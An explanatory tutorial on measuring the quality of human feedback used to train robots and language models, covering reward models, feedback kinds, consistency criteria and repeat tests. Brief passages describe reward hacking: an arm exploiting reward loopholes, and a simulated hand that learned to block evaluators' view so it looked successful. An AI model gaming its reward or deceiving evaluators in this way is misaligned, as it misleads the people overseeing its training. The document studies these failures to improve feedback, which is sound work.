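# How to Judge the Quality of Human Feedback in Interactive Reinforcement Learning

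## How agents learn from people's feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. In interactive reinforcement learning, people give the program feedback while it learns, either in place of scores defined by a programmer or in addition to them. People make mistakes and disagree, so anyone who trains a system this way has to judge how good the feedback is.

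Reinforcement learning researchers call the learner an agent. At each moment the agent is in some state, or situation, and takes an action that leads to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The reward is a number that scores each action in the state where the agent took it. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over a whole attempt.

For a robot arm that has to set a cup down on a table, the state includes its joint angles and camera images, and the actions are commands to its motors. One attempt, from picking up the cup to letting go of it, is a trajectory. A short stretch of a trajectory, shown as a video clip, is a segment.

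### Why people's judgments stand in for a programmed reward

An obvious reward for the arm is one point whenever the cup ends up on the table. But the arm could earn that point by dropping the cup from a few centimetres up. It would also almost never earn the point early in training, so it would have little to learn from. A programmer might add smaller rewards for bringing the cup closer to the table, but the arm might then collect those by hovering just above it without ever letting go. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the general problem that a reward for success alone is often too sparse to learn from, and that adding smaller rewards, the usual remedy, gives the agent more loopholes. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, add that in many real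 problems, writing down a valid reward is as hard as solving the task.

Most people can nevertheless see at a glance that a cup has landed badly. But they can't score every action, because modern agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this by training a reward model, a function that predicts how highly people would rate a behaviour. The model learns from people's judgements of a small sample of clips, and its predictions serve as the reward for everything else the agent does. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

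### Kinds of feedback

People can teach the arm in several ways. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of things the person could have done, in which the person tends to pick a good option. The size of the set varies widely between kinds of feedback.

| Kind of feedback | What the person does in the cup task | What the person chose from |
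|---|---|---|
| Good/bad signal | Presses thumbs up or thumbs down after a clip | Two buttons |
| Rating | Gives a clip 4 out of 5 | The points on the scale |
| Comparison | Watches two clips and picks the better one | The two clips |
| Correction | Pushes the arm onto a better path as it moves | Every push they could have given |
| Demonstration | Steers the arm through the whole task | Every way of setting down the cup |
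| Action advice | Recommends the next move from the arm's present position | The moves open to the arm at that point |

This view of feedback also covers behaviour that nobody meant as teaching. Suppose someone hits the off switch while the arm is swinging the cup towards a laptop. They could have done nothing, so Jeon and colleagues read the act as a comparison in which the person preferred the arm frozen in mid-air to whatever it was about to do.

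A demonstration can rule out many more candidate rewards than a comparison, because the person chose it over every other way of doing the task. But it is much harder to give, because the person must be able to do the task well with the robot's body. The designer also has to guess which alternatives the person had in mind, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward.

Ratings and good/bad signals take less skill to give, but they have no built-in point of reference. Two people may rate the same clip 3 and 4, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that a judgment of a single clip usually depends on how well the agent has been performing. In a comparison, the other clip is the reference. This helps explain why comparisons have become one of the most common kinds of feedback, although each answer provides little information.

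It also matters who initiates the feedback. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put people in virtual reality near a moving robot. Some gave feedback when they chose to, and others when the system asked for it. Volunteered feedback more closely matched how safe people later said they had felt.

In the cup task, people watch pairs of short clips and say which is better. For example, the arm in clip A might lower the cup slowly and set it flat, while in clip B it moves faster and the cup rocks on its rim before settling.

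### The training loop

Each such question is a query. Training with comparisons repeats five steps:

1. The arm makes some attempts with its current policy, and the system records them.
2. The system cuts clips from the recordings and puts pairs of them to a person as queries.
3. The person answers.
4. The system adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers so far.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward that the model predicts, and the arm makes new attempts.

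Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel, so the agent did not have to wait for answers. Each clip lasted one to two seconds. A person could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The system discarded queries that people could not compare. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 900 answers, given in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour that had no ready-made reward.

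The policy learns from the answers only through the reward model, which generalises from a few hundred clips to everything the arm does. A mistaken answer about one clip can therefore change the scores of thousands of moments that nobody has watched. The queries also change during training. At first, many pairs will compare a dropped cup with an upright one, and anyone can answer. Once the arm is competent, both cups land upright and the difference may be a slight wobble.

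### From answers to rewards

To fit the reward model, the system needs a rule that links rewards to choices. Most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards over clips A and B, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50% when the totals are equal and approaches 0% or 100% as the gap grows.

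The number β, which many papers call the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly the difference in reward affects people's choices. Suppose clip A's reward is 1 higher than clip B's. At β = 0, people choose at random. At β = 1, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, that a person prefers clip A, so about 27 of every 100 answers would favour the worse clip. At β = 3, the probability is 95%, and about 5 of every 100 answers would favour the worse clip.

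Training uses the formula in reverse, to find the rewards that make the known answers most probable. Each answer pushes up the predicted reward of the clip the person chose and pushes down the other, more strongly when the answer is more surprising. Suppose the reward model already puts clip A ahead by 1, and a distracted person picks B. At β = 3, that mistake pushes the rewards about four times as hard as it would at β = 1, because a higher β represents a person who errs less often.

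*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows, through analysis and experiments, that overestimating people's reliability by setting β too high is particularly harmful to the learned reward. The plain formula makes an error almost impossible when one clip is far better, yet people sometimes press the wrong button even on easy pairs. To allow for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the chance of a wrong answer is always at least 5%.

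Most systems use the same β for every person and query. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies β from one answer to the next, so that answers that seem less reliable count for less.

The answers alone don't determine β. A reward difference of 1 at β = 3 and a reward difference of 3 at β = 1 both give a 95% chance of choosing the better clip, so the same answers could come from reliable judges comparing similar clips or less reliable judges comparing very different ones. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that estimating β requires some clips whose rewards are already known, and nobody has these for most real tasks.

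A low β can also come from careful people who value more than one quality. If clip A is gentler and clip B is faster, someone who cares about both qualities may pick A today and B tomorrow, even though they see both clips clearly, and the formula treats the change as noise. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with real robot arms, on tasks such as laying a table. People named the qualities they were judging, such as speed or carefulness, and gave a separate preference on each. Across six tasks, the resulting policies beat methods that used a single overall preference or only a success signal by 38 percentage points. The method also changed how the policy learns from the answers, so better questions may not account for the whole gain.

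### Where people's feedback is in use

Robots that do physical work now learn from several kinds of feedback. According to the robotics company Physical Intelligence, it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half the time with demonstrations alone, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time. In *π∗0.6*, the company's researchers (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) therefore started with demonstrations and then let the robots attempt the tasks themselves. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without a break, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the robots' output per hour and roughly halved their failures.

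Comparisons had their major success in language models in 2022, with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its developers first trained the model on answers that people had written, then fitted a reward model to people's comparisons and ran reinforcement learning against it. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that developers began adding rewards that a program can verify in 2024, such as a reward for correctly answering a mathematics problem, and that these became the main driver of training for some leading models in 2025. The survey also reports that several developers now train a set of specialist models and then teach a single model to match them.

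Human comparisons remain useful for qualities that no program can check, though many developers now get some comparisons from other AI models. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the exact balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown. Human data is expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered over about six weeks, as small, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because the early quality is poor.

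Discarding bad feedback requires a way to recognise it, but few robotics researchers have checked whether the feedback people give is correct. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies, published between 2020 and 2025, in which people trained robots that work alongside them. Eight of the studies recorded how much feedback people gave, and two recorded whether it was correct.

Suppose the cup project has collected its 700 answers. Each record holds two clips and a choice, but it doesn't show whether the person was paying attention or whether the reward model could already have predicted the answer. Metz and colleagues reduced dozens of terms for good feedback in the research literature to seven criteria, but someone still has to apply them to the records to judge whether the answers are any good.

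## Deciding what good feedback has to do

Metz and colleagues drew their seven criteria by surveying 141 papers published from 2008 to 2024. They grouped the criteria by whether each one matters for the person who gives the feedback, the interface that records it, or the learner that trains on it.

| Where it matters | Criterion | Question | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Expressiveness | Can people say what they mean? | Offer several kinds of feedback and count which ones people choose |
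| Person | Ease | How much time and effort does an answer take? | Give people a workload questionnaire |
| Interface | Definiteness | Does the system know how certain an answer is? | Ask people how sure they are |
| Interface | Context independence | Would the answer be the same in other circumstances? | Ask the same query at different stages of training or with a different screen layout |
| Learner | Precision | Does the answer stay the same when someone asks again? | Repeat some queries and count the unchanged answers |
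| Learner | Unbiasedness | Are the answers free of errors that lean one way? | Compare answers with a reference set, meaning queries with known answers |
| Learner | Informativeness | Does the answer tell the learner something new? | Compare the reward model's uncertainty before and after the answer |

Definiteness, the least obvious of the seven, concerns how much information the system has about an answer, not how sure the person is. "Clip A, but I'm guessing" is more definite than "clip A" alone, because the system can give the guess less weight.

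The seven criteria overlap. If a tired person starts to favour whichever clip is on the left, their answers depend on the time of day, are biased towards one side and differ from the ones they gave in the morning. Those answers fail on context independence, unbiasedness and precision. The criteria therefore work better as a checklist than as scores to add up, because a total would count some faults several times.

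### Repeatability, agreement, accuracy and validity

Metz and colleagues put repeatability, accuracy and the rate of human error together under precision. They describe precise feedback as close to a correct value that nobody can observe directly. But answers can vary very little and still be wrong: someone who always picks the worse clip is perfectly precise. Four properties need separate names:

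- **Repeatability:** the same person gives the same answer to the same query.
- **Agreement:** different people give the same answer.
- **Accuracy:** the answer matches the right one, according to some standard such as a force sensor under the table.
- **Validity:** the answer is about what the designer wanted to know.

Suppose the designer of the cup task wants the arm to be gentle. Each property can hold while another fails.

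| What happens | What holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person always picks the gentler arm, and another always picks the quicker one | Repeatability | Agreement |
| The camera looks straight down, so nobody sees that the arm in clip A drops the cup the last centimetre, and everyone picks A | Agreement | Accuracy |
| In every reference pair the slower arm is also the gentler one, and a person judges only by speed | Accuracy on the reference set | Validity |
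| A person looks for gentleness, but the two landings are so similar that they pick A today and B tomorrow | Validity | Repeatability |

Something like the camera problem has happened with a real training method. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe a simulated robotic hand meant to grasp an object. The people who judged it saw only flat images, so they couldn't tell whether the hand was moving towards the object or into their line of sight to it. The hand learned to move into their line of sight.

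A person who judges a robot arm only by how slowly it moves does no harm as long as slow movements are gentle. But if the policy learns to knock a cup over slowly, that person will give the failure good feedback.

Repeating queries can set an upper limit on a person's accuracy, but not a lower one. Suppose a person answers 100 queries twice and changes 20 answers. If every query has two options and one right answer, exactly one of the two answers to each of those 20 queries is wrong. At least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, so accuracy is at most 90%. If the person changes no answers, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

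The same arithmetic applies to two people. In three language-model projects that Casper and colleagues cite, people agreed with each other or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time. If each question had two options and one right answer, the average accuracy of the two parties compared was at most 82% where agreement was 63%, and at most 89% where it was 77%. But if they wanted different things from the model, some of the disagreements weren't mistakes.

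Accuracy also depends on the standard that answers are checked against. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of robot clips, with each clip's programmed reward shown above it. In some pairs, most of them preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Checking answers against the programmed reward would count these as errors, although they contain the human judgment that the reward lacks. Volunteers could also consult the displayed reward when they were unsure, so some answers to close pairs may repeat it rather than reflect their own judgment.

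Consistency checks cannot establish validity. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes four checks: asking again later, rewording the question, changing the order of the options, and comparing answers to related questions. A person who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" could pass all four, even if the designer meant "emotionally supportive". The researchers recommend finding such differences through interviews, or through statistical tests of whether groups of people read the same question differently. People could also read the cup query differently, because "Which is better?" leaves each person to decide what "better" means.

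### Conflicts between the criteria

A yes/no button is easy to use and leaves little room for variation, but it carries at most one bit of information. A choice among n options carries at most log₂(n) bits, so a five-point rating can carry up to 2.3 bits, and a ranking of four clips, which has 24 possible orders, can carry up to 4.6. A demonstration can carry far more, but it takes more effort, and two good demonstrations of the same task can look different.

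The one-bit limit restricts what people can express. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) points out that if both arms smash the cup, a person can call the clips equal but can't say that both are terrible. A person giving ratings can. People who rated clips for the study reported a low workload, although the researchers found large differences between raters.

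Comparisons also don't record how much better one option is. Casper and colleagues give an example in which a person always values option A at 1. They value option B at 10 on 40% of occasions and at 0 on the other 60%, when they overlook its merits. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to give A a higher reward, although B's average value is 4.

Researchers disagree about which kind of feedback is easiest to give. Casper and colleagues hold that scoring takes more mental effort than comparing, but Kharyal and colleagues cite experiments by White and colleagues in 2024 that found the opposite. The answer may depend on the task and the scale, so a designer can't assume that comparisons are easier.

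In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) measured the workload of comparisons and of demonstrations in which people moved a robot arm by hand. Two groups of 12 people filled in the same questionnaire. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference could have been chance, and most of it disappeared when the researchers left out physical demand. There was little sign that comparisons took less mental effort.

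Selecting for one criterion can also change another. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 100 people's scores of how harmful requests to an AI system were. People who scored similar requests more consistently also gave higher harm scores, by about 13 points out of 100. Removing the less consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. A designer who kept only the most consistent people would therefore also be choosing stricter ones. Whether the filtered scores would train a better reward model is an open question.

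### Why informativeness depends on the learner

At the start of training, a reward model learns a lot from an answer that prefers an upright cup to a dropped one. After 300 such answers, the model can predict the next one almost perfectly, so the 301st adds very little, even if the clips, the person and the answer are the same as before. How informative an answer is therefore depends partly on what the learner already knows.

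Merker and colleagues used this idea to choose queries for a simulated arm that carries a cup of coffee. A person's demonstrations might show clearly that the arm should avoid a laptop but give little information about how far it should stay from people. The system keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards the unreliable information about people, and assumes that objects such as an apple are irrelevant. It then asks about pairs of movements that differ in their distance from people.

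In simulations of this task and a similar one, this method recovered the wanted reward better than a standard method that also chose its queries by information gain. The advantage was 13% after five queries and 11% after ten. The standard method started with everything the demonstrations seemed to imply, some of it false, and had to use its early queries to correct the errors. A wrongly confident learner can misjudge which answers it needs.

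The new method also did better in a study with 12 people, but the researchers gave the system a correct list of the gaps in its knowledge. The study shows the value of asking about known gaps, but it did not test whether the system could find them on its own.

For some queries, the system also showed people which feature it was uncertain about. This made the queries easier to answer and improved the learned reward. But people did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and some disliked having to focus on one feature. In the simulations, answers about a single feature helped quickly at first, but they gave the system no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

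Surprising answers change the reward model most, and a careless mistake can be very surprising, so a large change in the model doesn't prove that an answer was good. Informativeness is a useful measure of quality only alongside some check on accuracy.

It is also hard to reconstruct afterwards, so the system has to save the reward model, or at least its prediction, before each answer.

### What the framework takes for granted

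Metz and colleagues define precision and unbiasedness by assuming that each person has a hidden reward, which their answers reveal more or less faithfully. They acknowledge in footnotes that this assumption is disputed, and that there may be no true reward for matters of taste. Casper and colleagues argue that people's preferences depend on context and change over time, and that it may be a mistake to represent them as a reward.

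Some answers seem to have no stable preference behind them. Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who had given the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply from a chatbot, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They then examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 the person had no real preference, and that in 14 the person had constructed one on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the figures don't show how common the problem is.

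Philosophical objections go further. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a system that models only the preferences leaves out those reasons and values. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), some pairs of options are incommensurable, meaning neither option is better and the two aren't equal.

Suppose clip A is gentler, clip B is quicker, and a person can't choose between them. If the two were equally good, making A slightly gentler should lead the person to choose A. If the person still can't choose, the clips probably weren't equal, and forcing an answer would record a preference the person doesn't have.

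If there is no hidden reward, a changed answer isn't necessarily an error, and there may be no true value for a biased answer to depart from. Ease, expressiveness, definiteness and context independence don't depend in the same way on assuming a hidden reward.

The assumption is still reasonable for many queries. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people usually have stable preferences when one option is clearly better, and that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. People don't need to construct a preference for an upright cup over a smashed one, for example. The assumption is more doubtful late in training, when both landings are good and the remaining differences are matters of taste. Those are often the pairs the reward model still has to learn about.

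Metz and colleagues also rank kinds of feedback by how consistent they expect people to be. From least to most consistent, these are demonstrations, corrections, ratings and comparisons. They reason that people vary less when they have fewer ways to answer. This is plausible, but they present it as an expectation, not a finding.

Later work has tested parts of the framework without settling that ranking. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback and found that other kinds often matched or beat comparisons. But they set the amount of error in the simulated feedback themselves, so the results can't show which kind real people give most consistently. Of the 20 robot studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, five measured mental workload and five measured satisfaction. Experiments by Merker and colleagues support the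 view that informativeness depends on what the learner already knows, though only for one kind of task.

### Choosing what to measure

Few projects can afford to measure all seven criteria well. The following procedure narrows them down, with the cup task as the example.

1. **Say what the answers should be about.** Replace "Which is better?" with "Which arm sets the cup down more gently?" Then ask a few people to explain a dozen of their answers. If they talk about speed, rewrite the question before measuring anything else.

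2. **Decide whether the question has a right answer.** A force sensor can show which landing was gentler, so the designer can build a reference set and measure accuracy and bias. No sensor can show which movement looks friendlier. For a question like that, measure each person's repeatability, and treat disagreement between people as a possible difference in taste.

3. **Try out the kind of feedback.** Let a few people use it for a full session, and measure ease and expressiveness. If they often want to say that both clips are bad, add that option or collect some ratings. If they slow down or complain of tiredness, shorten the session.

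4. **Look for the most damaging likely failure.** With many paid strangers working quickly, it is probably careless answers, so measure repeatability and accuracy. With one expert whose time is expensive, it is wasted questions, so measure informativeness and ease. If collection lasts for weeks while the arm improves, people's standards may drift, so measure context independence. If the arm will work in many homes, measure agreement as well, because a single reward may not suit everyone.

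5. **Record what nobody can recover later.** For each answer, save which clip was on the left, when the person answered, how long they took, how sure they were, and what the reward model predicted beforehand. Allow "can't compare" as an answer separate from "equal".

6. **Decide in advance what each result would change.** For example, the designer might plan to show longer clips if people change more than a fifth of their answers on repeated queries. If no result for a criterion would change the plan, leave it out and use those queries for training.

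## Testing whether a person gives the same answer twice

A repeat test asks the same person some queries twice and counts how many answers change. It needs no reference set, so it works even for matters of taste. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes it as the standard but slow and expensive way to measure one person's consistency. In the cup task, each repeat uses up a query that could have shown two new clips.

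The repeats still help with training. If someone picks clip A from a pair and later picks clip B from the same pair, training on both answers pulls the clips' predicted rewards towards each other, which is right if the clips are about equally good.

### Setting up the test

Repeating a random sample of each person's queries gives the fairest estimate of their consistency, because repeating only close pairs will lower the figure and repeating only easy pairs will raise it.

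Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's queries, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. These two rules can conflict when a small project splits its queries among several people. If one person gives all 700 answers in the cup task, repeating 5% means 35 repeats, which satisfies both rules. With ten people giving 70 answers each, the same rate is only three or four repeats per person, and 20 repeats for everyone would add 200 queries.

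Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. If someone gives the same answer on 16 of 20, their long-run rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the range is 71% to 87%. Twenty repeats can show that a person is guessing, but usually not which of two careful people is more consistent.

Repeating the same queries for everyone helps a designer see whether changed answers come from particular people or from particular queries. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked ten people what a robot should do in 1,800 pictured scenes. They showed every person the same 20 randomly chosen scenes twice, without marking them as repeats.

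The delay has to be long enough for people to forget their first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 20 other queries in between, and preferably a different session. For research on the feedback itself, they suggest one to two weeks. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five people each re-rated 60 images five months after first rating them. The rank correlation between a person's two sets of ratings was 0.788, where 1 means both sets put the images in the same order. Different people's ratings matched significantly less well.

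Over five months, though, people may change their minds. Retesting them after two different delays helps separate such changes from ordinary error. If a person repeats 90% of their answers after an hour but only 75% after a week, momentary carelessness is probably not the only cause.

Repeated queries should look exactly like new ones and be mixed in with them. Memorable clips, such as a cup smashing on the floor, need a longer delay before the repeat.

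The system should also swap left and right in half of the repeats and check whether the person chose the same clip both times. Without swaps, someone who always presses the left button would look perfectly consistent. With them, that person would choose the same clip in only half of the repeats.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a test in which people rated how similar two AI-written responses were on a five-point scale. Every repeated pair appeared in reverse order, and no second rating differed from the first by more than one point. But when a test reverses every repeat and finds many changes, the designer can't tell whether the order or the passage of time caused them. Reversing only half of the repeats lets the designer compare how often ratings change with and without the reversal.

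### What repeat agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose each query has two options and one right answer, and a person is right with probability q each time, independently of their earlier answer. They give the same answer twice if they are right both times, with probability q², or wrong both times, with probability (1 − q)²:

Repeat agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

| Chance of being right (q) | Right both times | Wrong both times | Repeat agreement |
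|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 68% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 81% | 82% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A person who is right 90% of the time will change about 18% of their answers when shown the same pairs again, if their errors are independent. Someone who is right 10% of the time will change just as many, and someone who is always wrong will be 100% consistent. Repeats alone therefore can't show whether a person is usually right or usually wrong, but a few easy pairs with known answers can.

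If the person is right more than half the time, the designer can work backwards from the repeat agreement r:

q = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

At 80% agreement, the formula gives a q of about 89%, just below the 90% ceiling that follows from counting changed answers. The ceiling holds whatever causes the errors, but the formula's single estimate depends on assuming that errors are independent and equally likely on every query.

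That second assumption usually makes the estimate too high. Suppose a person always gets the easy half of the pairs right and guesses on the hard half. They will repeat 75% of their answers, and the formula will put their accuracy at 85%, but their true accuracy is 75%.

Memory inflates the estimate too. If a person who is right 90% of the time remembers 30% of their first answers and repeats them, agreement rises from 82% to 87%.

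A designer who collects comparisons can also check for inconsistency without repeating any questions. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* proposes checking whether a person's preferences form a consistent order. Someone who prefers clip A to B, B to C, and C to A has no consistent order. Under the same assumptions as before, such a cycle occurs with probability q(1 − q), which is 9% for a person who is right 90% of the time. That is half the share of answers they would change in a repeat test. The check doesn't work for ratings, because numbers always form an order. It also misses someone who is always wrong, because a fully reversed order has no cycles.

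Good/bad signals need a further correction. A person who presses thumbs up on 90% of clips without watching them will match their own earlier answers 82% of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the table. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, allows for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This person's kappa is 0. Someone who also pressed thumbs up 90% of the time but repeated 91% of their answers would have a kappa of 0.5.

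### Good/bad signals and ratings in a robot task

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023), Yu, Aronson and colleagues tested the common belief that ratings are too noisy for training robots. They recruited 90 online workers to watch three-second clips of a robot arm reaching for a button and pressing it. Half of the workers judged each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Everyone watched 100 clips, then watched the same 100 again in the same order without being told they were repeats. Three robotics experts who tried the test beforehand did not notice the repetition.

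The last column of this table shows the agreement that would come from choosing every option equally often at random.

| Feedback | What counted as the same answer | Repeat agreement | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad | The same button | 76.3% | 50% |
| Score from 0 to 10 | The same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| Score from 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| Score from 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

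People who gave scores were much less consistent than the other group when only exact matches counted, but the difference disappeared when scores within two points of each other counted as matches. Scoring took almost no extra time, as both groups averaged about half an hour for the whole task.

A two-point tolerance is generous, because it accepts as many as five of the eleven possible scores. Ratings still compare well with good/bad signals after accounting for random choice. But people rarely use the whole scale, and someone who gives only 6s, 7s and 8s will always be within two points of their earlier score, whatever they watch. A fairer baseline is to shuffle a person's second set of scores among the clips and count how many still match.

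Many people's standards also shifted. For 74 of the 90 people, the average moved by more than half a point out of 10, or by more than five percentage points for good/bad signals. Random changes would explain part of this. If a person changes 24 of 100 good/bad answers at random, their average will move that far about 30% of the time. But 33 of the 45 people (73%) who gave good/bad signals shifted that much, and across both groups 48 people became more generous while 26 became harsher.

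The design can't show why. Everyone saw the second round straight after the first, so practice, tiredness and growing leniency could all have contributed.

A uniform shift in a person's scores can make their ratings look worse than they are. Someone who adds one point to every score the second time has no exact matches but still ranks every clip in the same order. The average change and the rank correlation are therefore worth reporting alongside the share of matching scores.

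### STEADY and later ways to handle unstable ratings

A score of 6 may be praise from one person and a complaint from another. Yu and colleagues designed STEADY (Stabilizing Teacher Assessment Dynamics) to find the line between good and bad from each person's own scores.

1. It splits the first 20 scores at their average, into a good group and a bad group.
2. It tries each new score in both groups and keeps it in whichever one leaves the groups further apart.
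3. It gives the score a weight. Scores on the side of their group that is furthest from the other group count for more.
4. If the score could plausibly belong to either group, it reduces the overlap by moving the lowest good score to the bad group and the highest bad score to the good group.

The agent then learns from the good/bad label multiplied by the weight. The researchers trained a separate policy on each person's feedback and ran each one ten times on the real robot, where total reward could range from −50 to 14. Policies trained with STEADY averaged 4.22 more reward than those trained on good/bad signals, and 5.12 more than those trained on raw scores. Raw scores therefore did slightly worse than good/bad signals, and improved on them only after processing. The researchers tested STEADY on one simple task, using the same feedback that had motivated its design.

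Later methods tolerate unstable ratings in other ways. Kharyal and colleagues tested theirs, called R4, by moving some simulated ratings one category up or down. With 80% of the ratings moved, R4 did about as well as an earlier rating method with 10% moved. Real people may be less stable than this. In the button study, about 42% of repeated scores changed by two points or more, although that study used a finer scale.

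Metz and colleagues simulated several kinds of feedback and added errors to the underlying reward, so mistakes occurred mainly in pairs that were nearly equal. They call for studies with people to determine how much error is realistic, and repeat tests can help with this.

A simpler approach is to give consistent people more weight. Zhang and colleagues did this when averaging benchmark results across people. In each scene, a person could select any of five robot actions, and the person's weight was the share of these selections that stayed the same in the repeats. People selected an average of 2.24 actions per scene, so someone who chose at random would match about half of their earlier decisions and get about half the weight of a perfectly consistent person. Subtracting chance agreement first, as kappa does, would reduce that person's weight to about zero.

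### Inconsistent scores in language-model data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful requests to an AI system were. The researchers used a program to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which was roughly one standard deviation of the differences in both datasets.

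| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |
| Inconsistent share for the median person | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. In an appendix, they apply the same similarity threshold to a pool of 43,933 pairs and find that 54.9% are inconsistent.

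Many of these pairs were not true repeats. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM cases, but the prompts and replies were both identical in only 65. In some of the other cases, the person may have judged the replies differently because one was better. Of the 65, 44 also involved the same chatbot. The researchers classified these 44 cases, which include the "Hello" exchange.

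Besides the cases of no real preference and of preferences formed on the spot, the researchers attributed four cases to misreading or confusion and judged the last to be a real but unsettled opinion. In one of the four, the chatbot had just repeated the question, and the same person scored the reply 47 one time and 1 the other. All 18 cases involving greetings or other small talk fell into the "no real preference" group, partly because the researchers used the type of content to help decide the category.

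The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of requests. The researchers judged three pairs equivalent in meaning. In the other four, one request was more harmful than the other, so people should have scored them differently. Those four pairs supplied 392 of the 673 observations. For the equivalent pairs, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

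The finding that filtering reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests is based on a different measure. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random groups of that person's scores. This doesn't test whether a person would give the same score twice. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy risks from serious ones will have widely varying scores within that theme, even if they would give each request the same score again.

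The filtering simulation also drew only five people at a time for each request, so close verdicts could easily change. The more consistent half reversed 17 of the whole group's verdicts, and the less consistent half reversed 11.

The researchers also tested whether people's age, education, politics or psychological traits predicted how inconsistent their answers were, and found almost no relationship. A designer therefore can't expect to find consistent people by screening for these traits.

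### Strong and slight preferences

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a true repeat test. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant. Participants could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

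| First answer | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

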